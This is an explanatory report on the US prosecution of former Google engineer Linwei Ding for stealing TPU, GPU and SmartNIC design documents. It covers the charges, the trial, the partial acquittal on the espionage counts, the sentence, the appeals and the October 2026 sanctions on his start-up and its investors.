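# The Linwei Ding case and US prosecutions for theft of AI trade secrets

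## What was taken from Google, how, and which laws apply

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon, is a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and copied confidential documents about its AI supercomputers to a personal account while working with two start-ups in China. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August and on 1 September sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing, according to the legal news service MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network.

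### The technology

Large AI models are too big to fit on one chip, so companies that train them wire thousands of chips together and split the work. Google uses both graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from Nvidia, and Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it designs for AI work. It trains its Gemini models on TPUs, which it also rents to other companies.

Google's cluster management system is software that assigns work to the thousands of chips in a data centre so that they operate as one machine. Prosecutors called it the "brain" of the system. The SmartNIC is a network card that takes over networking tasks from a server's main processor, so that data moves between machines with little delay.

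In February 2025 a grand jury replaced an earlier, shorter set of charges with a new one. Prosecutors sorted the material into seven categories of trade secret in this document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025):

1. Instruction sets, protocols and internal specifications for the four main parts of the TPU: its main processing core, a second core for "sparse" calculations, the interface to fast memory, and the links between chips.
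2. Documents on the design, performance and operation of TPU chips and of the machines and systems built from them.
3. Design documents for the software that manages TPUs, lets them communicate and allocates them to different jobs.
4. Documents on the design, performance and operation of Google's custom GPU machines and systems.
5. Design documents for the software that lets GPUs communicate and allocates them to jobs.
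6. Design specifications for a proprietary chip component on the SmartNIC.
7. Design documents for the SmartNIC's networking software.

The 2025 list has no separate category for the cluster management system, although the system had its own count in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), alongside counts for TPU version 4, TPU version 6 and the GPU systems. The closest item is the allocation software in categories three and five.

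None of the seven categories covers model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) or the methods for training a model. Someone with every document on the list could not have run Gemini, but would have had a detailed account of how Google builds the machines that Gemini trains on. The two sides disputed at trial how much that account would be worth to a newcomer. Government experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", as prosecutors put it in closing arguments reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, a defence expert, found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the documents to replicate even parts of the system.

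### The two crimes

Both crimes require a trade secret, and the U.S. Code (2021) sets two conditions for one. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because the public does not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Reasonable measures would ordinarily include limiting access and telling employees that the information is confidential, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016). The measures need only be reasonable, so a company can meet this condition even if its documents are taken.

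Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832) means taking, copying, uploading or knowingly receiving a trade secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner. The person must also know or intend that this will injure the owner, and the secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Each count carries a maximum of 10 years in prison.

Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) covers nearly the same list of acts, but the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section requires that the person intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, agent or instrumentality. A foreign instrumentality is a body, such as a company or institute, that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or directs. The maximum sentence is 15 years per count. The Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, the model jury instruction for federal courts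 in California and other western states, lists the foreign-benefit requirement first among the elements that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt.

In Ding's case, only that element distinguished the two sets of charges. Prosecutors charged each of the seven categories twice over the same dates, once as theft and once as espionage. Stealing a secret to enrich a private Chinese start-up is theft. It becomes espionage only if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit the Chinese state or something it controls. Copying a secret with the necessary intent is enough for either crime, even if the thief never uses it or passes it on. The charged dates run from June 2022 to 17 April 2023, so it matters what Ding was doing in those months and for whom.

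### The copying, 2019 to 2024

Ding signed Google's employment agreement in February 2019, started work on 13 May and signed the code of conduct the next day. He worked on the software platform for Google's supercomputing data centres, including software that made GPUs run efficiently, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential material about the centres' hardware and software. He took notes from the start, according to Eliot Chen's account of the trial for The Wire China, a news magazine that covers Chinese business. He copied text or screenshots from Moma, Google's internal website, into Apple Notes on his work MacBook, which also contained his summary of a self-help book. His lawyers told the jury that these were personal notes to help him remember what he had learned on the job.

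In August 2020 Ding began talking to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies over 2021 and early 2022 without much success. The recruiter then found Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology (Rongshu), a young data security company that wanted a chief technology officer. Ding and Yuan spoke by video in May 2022.

On 21 May 2022, the same month as his call with Yuan, Ding converted 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google account. He did the same in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600 documents. Prosecutors later classed 55 of these as trade secrets. On about 13 June, a few weeks after the first upload, Ding began receiving emails about the job at Rongshu, with an offer of 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), a bonus and stock.

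An exchange from that August bears on what Ding understood about confidentiality. Yuan sent him a screenshot that mentioned Moma, asked him to tell Rongshu's software group about it, and asked whether any confidentiality requirements applied. Ding, who still worked at Google, answered that the requirements covered the documents but did not cover knowledge once a person had left the job.

Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023. In December, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he began joining meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By February he and Yuan had a plan to buy a large number of AI chips, preferably Nvidia's, and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. Google's documents on GPU systems were probably more directly useful for this than those on TPUs. They named the project Zhisuan, "smart computing", and sought $5 million to $8 million for a cluster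 management system. Three large investment firms heard the pitch in April 2023, and none invested. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a more detailed explanation of the implementation.

Prosecutors told the jury that when investors asked for more technical detail, Ding uploaded more Google documents. The timing fits at least loosely, since prosecutors also said he uploaded a second batch of alleged trade secrets around the time he was founding the new company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). This series of uploads ended on 2 May 2023.

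Ding had resigned from Rongshu in late April, apparently after parting ways with Yuan. On 30 May he applied on Zhisuan's behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that invests $300,000 in each company it accepts for a 7 per cent stake. Prosecutors say he had founded Zhisuan by that day, because he was already acting as its chief executive, although he did not incorporate Shanghai Zhisuan Technology until October. They also alleged that he deceived MiraclePlus to get in. They said that his demonstration video showed technology Google had built, and that one of his references was a Google vice-president who had never met him and whose email address Ding had created himself. Ding did not tell Google about either start-up.

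MiraclePlus signed the agreement for its 7 per cent stake on 20 November 2023, and four days later Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The following week he circulated a company document that described Zhisuan's experience with Google's platform of ten thousand processors and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also sought state-owned companies and local officials as partners and customers that autumn, and in December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. Much of the evidence for the espionage charges came from this period, months after the uploads those charges covered.

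On 2 December, while still in China, Ding uploaded more files from Google's network to a second personal account. Google's security staff had flagged 66 files, some with information about Google employees, and suspected that Ding was about to change jobs and take colleagues with him. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December, at 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in Beijing. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said that he had kept the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had searched all his devices and accounts and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of non-public Google information. Fuller closed the case, but Ding had not mentioned the files from 2022 and early 2023, which were still in his first personal account.

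That same day Ding's intern scanned his badge at the entrance to his office building in California, as she had on 4 and 6 December. He had asked her to do this now and then while he travelled. She testified that he had not said he was going to China to raise money, and that employees often scanned badges for one another after Google began requiring them back in the office in 2023.

Later in December Ding downloaded the stolen documents from his cloud account to his own computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, dates this to less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned by email on 26 December, so the download must have come after he signed the statement on the 8th. On 14 December he had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

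On about 29 December, Google learned from someone outside the company, whose identity is not public, that Ding had presented in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It suspended his network access within an hour. The next morning he came to the campus on a guest badge, failed to log in, and deleted thousands of exported PDF files from his laptop. Google locked the laptop half an hour later. It collected his laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched the house on 6 January, the day before his flight. On 13 January they searched both personal accounts under a second warrant and found the copies still in the first account.

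### How the safeguards performed

The indictment describes Google's protections at length because prosecutors had to show that the company had taken reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets. In this case, those protections seem to have been much better at recording activity than at alerting Google to it.

| Safeguard | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Logging of file transfers, with a data loss prevention system | The uploads of December 2023; the logs also held a record of the earlier ones | The uploads of May 2022 to May 2023, while they were happening |
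| Access limited by job | Refused Ding some documents on 28 December 2023 | Everything his job entitled him to open |
| Checks comparing badge and login locations | Nothing, as far as the trial showed | A badge scan in California while his laptop was in China |
| Badges and entrance cameras | The intern on film, once investigators looked | The false badge scans on the days they happened |
| Device authentication and two-factor login | Nothing | An employee on his own work laptop |
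| Contracts, code of conduct and training | Nothing | Two undisclosed start-up roles and the copying itself |

Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, testified that the tool monitoring transfers relied on contextual information in a document, such as the names of its authors at Google or the internal folder it came from. Pasting the text into Apple Notes removed that information, which is why the monitoring failed. Eslinger (2026), in *Google Engineer Cut-And-Pasted To Evade Security, Jury Told*, reported similar testimony from a Google security manager. The tool also had to find a few suspicious transfers among some six million events that Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records each day. It still seems a weak safeguard, because copying text into a notes application takes no technical skill and plenty of employees must do it for innocent reasons.

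Access limits could not have stopped Ding from taking what his work required him to read. It is less clear how strict those limits were. Prosecutors said that Google restricted the trade secrets in all seven categories to employees whose duties related to the subject. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), the defence answered that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The defence also said that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently. Both sides could be right if they were describing different documents.

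The failure of the location check is harder to excuse. Prosecutors said the system was meant to send the security team an "Impossible Location Signal" when, for example, an employee's account logged in from one place while the same employee's badge opened a door in another. Ding created that mismatch in December 2023, and Google did not flag it. Google also automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China. Yet Ding uploaded files from there on 2 December, so either the limit did not take effect or it still allowed uploads.

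Google discovered this series of uploads on about 29 December 2023, a little over 19 months after the first upload on 21 May 2022 and nearly eight months after the last. It could have discovered them three weeks sooner, because on 8 December it knew that Ding was moving files to a personal account, and its logs already recorded the earlier uploads. Investigators did not review those records until the tip arrived, nine days before his flight.

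### How much he took, and what the jury found

Published figures for the theft run from 500 to 14,000, mostly because they count different things. Prosecutors cited more than 500 unique confidential files in the 2024 indictment and more than 1,000 in the 2025 one. Both figures are minimums for the same account and dates, so the increase does not mean that Ding kept copying. By 2026 the government had an exact count of 1,255 documents, with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Bloomberg's report on the opening statements gives 14,000 "files", almost certainly a mistake for pages. The 66 files that Google flagged in December 2023 went to the second account and are a separate matter.

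Most of the 1,255 documents were confidential but not alleged to be trade secrets. The trial concerned 105 of them. Those 105 totaled 2,425 pages, which is evidently the source of the Justice Department's "more than two thousand pages".

The jury accepted fewer still. It found Ding guilty on every count, but it also had to mark on the verdict form which items were trade secrets that he stole. According to the defence motion summarised in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), it found 97 of 112 alleged trade secrets unproved, which leaves 15. The defence's total is seven higher than the prosecution's 105 documents, so the two sides were probably not counting quite the same units. Each theft count covered one category, so the guilty verdicts imply at least one proven secret in each of the seven categories.

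In June 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the theft verdicts, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence, however, that Ding forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone or opened the notes again after uploading them.

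## Charges, trial and verdict, March 2024 to January 2026

### The first indictment

A grand jury indicted Ding on 5 March 2024. FBI agents arrested him the next day in Newark, California, two months after they had searched his house. Attorney General Merrick Garland announced the case, and said in the Department of Justice statement that Ding had stolen from Google "while secretly working for two companies based in China".

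This first Justice Department indictment contained four counts of trade secret theft. Two covered the chip architecture and software design of TPU versions 4 and 6. The third covered the hardware, software and performance of Google's GPU systems, and the fourth covered the design of the cluster management software. Prosecutors dated the first three thefts to between 1 June 2022 and 17 April 2023, and the fourth to about 1 June 2022.

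Prosecutors described both start-ups and the Beijing pitch but did not accuse Ding of trying to help the Chinese government, an accusation that a theft charge does not require.

### The espionage charges

On 4 February 2025 the grand jury replaced these charges with a superseding indictment, which sorted the material into the seven categories described above instead of by TPU version. It added the SmartNIC, which the 2024 counts had not covered. It charged each category twice, as theft in counts one to seven and as economic espionage in counts eight to fourteen. The maximum sentence rose from 40 years to 175, although The Wire China noted that defendants typically serve such sentences concurrently.

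The U.S. Department of Justice set out three pieces of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state:

- **17 November 2023:** Ding circulated a slide presentation to Zhisuan's employees, and it also went to potential investors. It cited a 2017 notice from the State Council, China's chief executive body, which called for high-performance computing infrastructure. It also quoted government rules on generative AI that encourage home-grown chips and software.
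- **December 2023:** Ding prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai. Such programmes offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring back knowledge from research jobs abroad. He wrote that his product would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".
- **14 December 2023:** An internal Zhisuan memo set out plans to sell services to state-controlled bodies, including government agencies and universities.

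The earliest of these items dates from 17 November 2023, seven months after the last day of the charged thefts. Prosecutors were therefore using what Ding wrote much later, when he was running a different company, to show the jury what he intended when he copied the files. That gap was one reason the espionage convictions were overturned in August 2026.

The slides alone also seem like weak evidence, because a founder raising money in an industry that the government promotes would be expected to mention the government's plans. The memo is stronger evidence because it identified state bodies as customers.

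### The motion to dismiss

Ding asked the court to dismiss the charges. At a hearing on 8 April 2025, Judge Chhabria indicated that he would probably refuse, but said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country (Eslinger, *Ex-Google Engineer Unlikely To Beat AI Trade Secrets Charges*, 2025). He also seemed torn over whether prosecutors had sufficiently alleged that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese state (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Googler’s AI Trade Secrets Espionage Charge Centers on Intent*, 2025).

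He denied the motion on 11 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Engineer Fails to Escape AI Espionage Prosecution* (2025). Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) gives the fullest account of his reasoning.

Ding's first argument was that there could be no espionage because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria answered that the statute does not require either, despite the word "espionage" in its title.

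Ding also argued that a foreign government could not benefit from secrets he had never disclosed. Chhabria held that it is enough to intend or know that the offense will benefit a foreign government. He read "benefit" broadly, to include reputational, strategic and tactical gains, noting that the theft statute requires an intent to "economically benefit" someone, while the espionage statute uses only the word "benefit".

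The closest question was whether prosecutors had alleged enough about Ding's own intent. Chhabria decided that they had because, according to the memo, Zhisuan was marketing to public universities and municipal governments and talking with them. This was enough to allege that Ding meant to serve government bodies directly. Chhabria was much more skeptical of the theories that Ding knew about China's AI initiatives and wanted to advance them. He wrote that it "seems dubious" that Ding intended to benefit the People's Republic, rather than himself through an opportunity it was providing. Those theories would succeed only if prosecutors proved an intended or known benefit to the state, "not solely China as a country".

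This distinction matters for other cases too. China's government wants a strong domestic AI industry, so almost any successful Chinese AI company helps it in some loose sense. If that were enough for economic espionage, nearly every theft for a Chinese AI start-up would qualify, and the espionage charge would add little except a longer sentence. But Chhabria's reading still left prosecutors a fairly easy route to conviction. Plans to sell to a state university might be enough, provided that Ding had them in mind when he stole the files. Prosecutors did not have to prove that a spy agency was involved or that he had handed over any documents.

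### Rulings on what the jury could hear

Later that month Chhabria threw out what Ding had told the FBI on the day of the search. Eighteen police officers and agents had come to his door at about 6 a.m. on a Saturday, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress*. Agents then questioned him for three hours in the back of an unmarked vehicle, as summarised in MLex's *Judge suppresses statements made to FBI during interrogation of ex-Google engineer* (2025). They did not read him his Miranda rights, the warning about silence and lawyers that US police must give before questioning someone in custody. Prosecutors could still use the evidence from his phone and computers, because the judge found that Ding had provided his passwords voluntarily.

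The Wire China quoted parts of the interview from court documents. Ding told the agents that he took notes on confidential material "only for my career". When they asked whether Google might see his Chinese start-up as a competitor, he said he had not thought of it like that. These answers suggest that he copied the material for his own advancement, which would probably have hurt him on the theft counts but might have helped him on the espionage counts.

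At trial on 14 January, Chhabria warned that the defence's portrayal of Google and the government as working together against Ding created a "grave danger" that he would admit the statements from the interview, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The Wire China's account, published after the verdict, still describes the interview as inadmissible, so jurors probably never heard it.

Another ruling limited the defence's expert testimony about Google's security. Ding's lawyers wanted to call James Pooley, an intellectual property lawyer. Chhabria allowed him to discuss best practice in protecting trade secrets and the trade-offs companies face, but not Google's own practices or its response to the copying, according to MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025). Ding's lawyers would therefore have to argue for themselves that Google fell short of best practice.

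Two weeks before the trial, the judge also doubted that a key defence expert "knows what he's talking about", according to *Former Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets faces US trial* (Swift and Miller, 2025). The judge found the constitutional questions about excluding the witness "unsettling", presumably because defendants have a right to present a defence.

### The two accounts of Ding

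The trial opened in San Francisco on 12 January 2026 and lasted 11 days, spread over two and a half weeks. Sixteen jurors heard the opening statements and 12 deliberated.

Prosecutors presented Ding as a "brazen" liar who misled others to enrich himself and the Chinese government (Miller, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer accused of stealing AI secrets was 'brazen' liar, US says*). Prosecutor Casey Boome said Ding stole because he wanted a better career than his own skill could give him. An FBI agent testified about the fake email account that Ding used to pose as a Google vice-president. A MiraclePlus intern had written to that account to arrange a reference call, and "Aamer" had agreed but asked for a phone call instead of video. The next day, prosecutors said, Ding downloaded a program that changes a speaker's voice in real time. It is unclear whether the call took place.

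The concealment made it harder to believe that Ding was only keeping study notes, because someone who thought he was doing only that would have less reason to hide it. It did not show that any document was a trade secret.

Boome told the jury that "it is not a crime to want to help China succeed," according to The Wire China. He argued that the crime was taking Google's technology, building a business on it and then offering to help a foreign government build the same thing.

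Lora Krsulich, for the defence, said the case was about two powerful entities targeting one person. She said Ding took notes and started a business in China, but questioned what connected the two. She argued that Google and the government were trying to turn a company's staff rules into criminal law. She told jurors that they were not there to decide whether Ding was a bad employee, because being one "is not a crime".

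Ding could break his employment contract by working for Rongshu, or by keeping confidential files, without committing either of the crimes charged. The prosecution had to prove that the files contained trade secrets and that Ding took them with the necessary intent.

### Whether the documents were trade secrets

The defence attacked every part of the legal definition of a trade secret. It argued first that much of the information was already public because Google had described the technology in patents. A patent makes public whatever it discloses, but engineers' internal documents can contain much that the patent leaves out. According to Law360, prosecutors called a computer science professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to show that the technology was not public and was extremely valuable.

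The second dispute was over Google's secrecy measures. Its security staff testified that one monitoring system, Santa, records about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity. Ding's copying and pasting had still got past another tool, WebProtect. This testimony was awkward for Google's reputation, but it probably helped the prosecution, because the law requires only reasonable measures.

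The defence had a better argument about access inside Google. Grant Fondo, Ding's lead lawyer, said in closing that over 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents and that some had no confidentiality notice, Bloomberg Government reported. He said of the labels, "No one seemed to know what the system was." Krsulich had told jurors in her opening that other items, including a picture of a cartoon, were labelled "Confidential" when they should not have been.

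The 160,000 figure comes from the defence lawyers' arguments, and press reports do not attribute it to a witness. Even if it is right, information does not automatically stop being a trade secret because many employees can read it. Google required every employee to sign an agreement to hold confidential information "in strict confidence", so a document that most of the company could read might still be secret from everyone outside it. The jury had to judge whether Google's precautions were reasonable, and the number of people with access was relevant to that question.

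Finally, the two sides disagreed about the documents' value. Krsulich compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle, worth little without the billions of dollars that Google had spent on the rest. *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears* (Miller, 2026) reports that Steve Novak, the defence expert who doubted that anyone could replicate Google's system from the documents, accepted that some of the information would be valuable to competitors. This concession weakened the defence's argument, since a trade secret must have value because it is secret, but it need not be enough to rebuild the whole system.

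### Whether Ding meant to help the Chinese state

A foreign policy expert testified for the prosecution on the same day as the MIT professor, to show that AI is a major priority for the Chinese government. Prosecutors then had to connect Ding to that priority, and most of their evidence for that connection came from his fundraising tour in autumn 2023.

In early November he told Lu Qi, the founder of MiraclePlus, about a meeting with Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai. He wrote that Lingang would invest 10 million yuan alongside Lu and provide computing power and project support. The next day he met officials at a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan signed an agreement with a research institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology to apply together for national and provincial projects. At the Beijing pitch, one slide listed prospective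 customers, including the state-owned supercomputer company Sugon, a think tank under China's industry ministry and a research arm of China Mobile.

The U.S. Department of Justice later said the trial evidence showed that Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and collaborating on custom machine-learning chips.

The jury also saw messages between Ding and a part-time employee, Wang Fei. When Wang praised their pitch, Ding replied that he would not dare go back to the US for some time, which suggests that he knew he was in trouble. Wang also compared their situation to that of Qian Xuesen, the US-educated engineer who returned to China in the 1950s and helped build its missile programme. Ding answered, "Haha let's stop this topic right here." That exchange shows at most that Wang saw the work as patriotic and that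 Ding did not want to discuss it in writing.

This is reasonable evidence that by November 2023 Ding wanted state bodies as partners and customers, but much weaker evidence of what he wanted in the spring of 2022, when he began uploading files and was looking for a job at a private company.

In closing arguments on 28 January, Fondo said of the documents, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," and told jurors that the government was asking them to speculate. Neither crime requires use or transfer, so this was an argument about intent, that Ding would be expected to have opened the files if he had copied them to build a company. Molly Priedeman, for the prosecution, replied that the dates of his copying lined up with his start-up activities.

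### The verdict

The jury began deliberating that afternoon and found Ding guilty on all 14 counts the next day, 29 January 2026, after about three hours in total. The FBI called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

Three hours of deliberation was short for this case. It allowed less than two minutes for each of the 105 technical documents, even if the jury spent no time on the question of intent.

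Fondo said he respected the verdict but disagreed with it. Chhabria ruled that Ding was not a flight risk and let him remain free until sentencing, according to Bloomberg Government.

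## Partial acquittal, sentence and sanctions, 2026

Three weeks after the trial, Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to acquit him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). They also asked for a new trial. Chhabria dealt with the theft counts first and upheld all seven.

Ding argued that prosecutors had improperly removed people of Chinese descent during jury selection. The Constitution forbids prosecutors to exclude potential jurors because of their race. Chhabria rejected the claim in June, as Law360 reported on the 15th.

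On 29 June the judge refused an acquittal or a new trial on the theft counts and postponed his decision on espionage. According to MLex, he wrote that Ding was "in the process of forming" Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. That seems generous to the prosecution for the earliest uploads, because in May 2022 Ding was only discussing a job at Rongshu, and the plan for Zhisuan came the next winter. But the theft counts did not depend on when Ding began forming Zhisuan, because an intent to benefit himself was enough.

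### Why the espionage convictions fell

The espionage counts depended on what Ding intended or knew when he took the files. Prosecutors could use his later conduct as evidence, but only to show what he had in mind at that time. The dates made this difficult:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding uploads his first batch of notes |
| June 2022 to 17 April 2023 | Period of the thefts charged in all 14 counts |
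| February to April 2023 | Ding plans Zhisuan and pitches it to private investment firms |
| 2 May 2023 | The main series of uploads ends |
| September and October 2023 | Earliest conduct discussed in court as evidence of plans to work with Chinese state bodies |
| November 2023 | Ding seeks state-owned partners and presents Zhisuan in Beijing |
| December 2023 | Ding applies to the Shanghai talent programme and downloads the stolen files to his own computer |

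The first evidence about state bodies dates from at least four months after the last charged theft. Chhabria questioned prosecutors about this gap at hearings on 12 May and 16 June.

Prosecutors first answered that the jury could infer an earlier plan. In May, Casey Boome said it would be "remarkable" to rule that no rational juror could find that Ding already had in mind what he did months later, Courthouse News reported. Chhabria called that "too great a leap". In June, Boome argued that a reasonable jury could date the plan to partner with state bodies back to May 2022, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Chhabria thought it a "real stretch" to find that intent even in spring 2023, and told prosecutors that they had never linked Ding's interest in state bodies to the thefts.

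Between April and November, three private investment firms heard Ding's pitch without investing, and he left Rongshu and started again on his own. He may have turned to state bodies only after those setbacks. Juries often infer intent from later conduct, and a founder who courts state-owned companies in November may well have considered them earlier, but the setbacks explain the timing at least as well as the government's account does. It is even harder to believe that he had state customers in mind in May 2022, before he had planned the company that would serve them.

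The government's other answer was that Ding committed another theft in December 2023, when he downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer. He was clearly seeking state partners by then, so this would have closed the gap. Prosecutor Roland Chang told the court in May that the uploads and the download were "two separate instances of the same crime". Chhabria replied that each upload could be a separate theft because Ding took different information each time, but that in the download he was only "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium".

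In June Chhabria asked how the download could be part of a crime that Ding had completed in April. Molly Priedeman replied that the uploads and the download involved the "same trade secrets, same scheme, same goal and continuing course of conduct".

The wording of the espionage statute partly supports the government on this point. It lists downloading alongside uploading and copying, and separately covers possessing a trade secret that one knows to be stolen. Prosecutors could perhaps have charged Ding with an offence committed in December.

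Chhabria also objected that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft, and a conviction has to rest on the case the jury heard. Grant Fondo, a lawyer for Ding, said prosecutors could have solved the problem at trial with "a few sentences" about what Ding intended when he downloaded the files.

On 20 August Chhabria entered a judgment of acquittal on all seven espionage counts. He ruled that there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). That disorganization probably hurt the government's theory of a single scheme, because someone who improvises from month to month is less likely to have planned state partnerships from the start. Adams and Brown (2026) similarly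 write in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent.

At the hearings, Chhabria's main difficulty with the espionage charges was that prosecutors could not show that Ding already planned to serve state bodies when he copied the files. Chhabria had ruled in 2025 that such plans could be enough. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* therefore described the problem too broadly when it explained the ruling as a failure to prove that Ding was working for China.

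### The sentence

The acquittal reduced Ding's maximum sentence from 175 years to 70. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000. Miller's figure is probably right, since Miller had covered the trial for a specialist legal news service. Either fine would be far below the maximum of $250,000 per count.

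The advisory federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for thefts with larger losses. The Next Web had predicted that the sentence would depend on the value of what Ding took and whether he meant to use it commercially. A term of less than a year suggests that Chhabria either judged the loss to be fairly small or went well below the recommended range.

The restitution is a poor measure of the technology's value, because restitution compensates a victim for actual losses and Google still had its designs.

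Ding is a Chinese citizen, so a sentence one day short of a year may affect whether he is deported. US immigration law treats a theft offence as an "aggravated felony" if the sentence is a year or more, which makes a non-citizen much easier to deport. Judges sometimes stop a day short for this reason, but that may not protect Ding if an immigration court puts his crimes in another category. He also cannot earn time off for good behaviour, which federal prisoners can get only on sentences of more than a year.

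### The appeals

Ding is appealing his conviction, MLex reported in October. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

Prosecutors normally cannot appeal an acquittal, because the Constitution bars a second trial for the same offence. They can appeal here because the jury convicted Ding before the judge acquitted him. If the government wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdicts without another trial, and Ding would be sentenced again.

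The government's chances on appeal are probably better than The Next Web implied. It described the standard for such an appeal as demanding, since the judge has found that no reasonable jury could convict. But the appeals court will decide the question without deferring to Chhabria, and must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the prosecution. The argument that jurors could infer an earlier plan therefore has a realistic chance. The argument about the download seems weaker, because the government would also have to show that it put that theory to the jury.

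Federal appeals often take more than a year. Unless a court lets Ding stay free during the appeal, he could finish his sentence before he learns whether the appeals court will reinstate the espionage convictions.

### The sanctions of October 2026

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA), a law signed in January 2023. The department had first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The October list covers:

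- Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, Ding's start-up.
- MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that invested in Zhisuan, under its legal name, Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management.
- Two venture funds that MiraclePlus manages, established in 2020 and 2022.
- Beijing Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan Enterprise Management Center, a partnership that the first of those funds wholly owns, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

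The list does not include Ding. PAIPA applies only to foreign persons, and its definition of a US person includes anyone in the United States, so he could not be listed while he remained there.

#### What they block

The U.S. Code offers a menu of twelve measures and requires the President to impose at least five on each listed entity. The five chosen here appear in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control:

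1. A freeze on all the entity's property under US jurisdiction and a ban on transactions with it, except for importing goods.
2. A ban on US financial institutions lending it more than $10 million in any 12-month period, with an exception for humanitarian work.
3. A ban on foreign exchange transactions under US jurisdiction in which it has an interest.
4. A ban on bank transfers and payments under US jurisdiction that involve its interests.
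5. A ban on Americans investing in it or buying significant amounts of its shares or debt.

The first measure has the most effect because it bars Americans from dealing with a company at all, which largely rules out lending to it or buying its shares. The other four mainly bring the total up to the legal minimum. The government did not use two other available sanctions: the Commerce Department's entity list, which restricts exports of American technology, and visa bans on company officers.

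It is unclear how much property the freeze will cover. OFAC lists the two funds in English as "Miracle Plus RMB Fund" I and II, which suggests that they hold Chinese currency, and they may have few assets that the United States can freeze. The ban on dealings could matter more if MiraclePlus has American investors, banks or suppliers.

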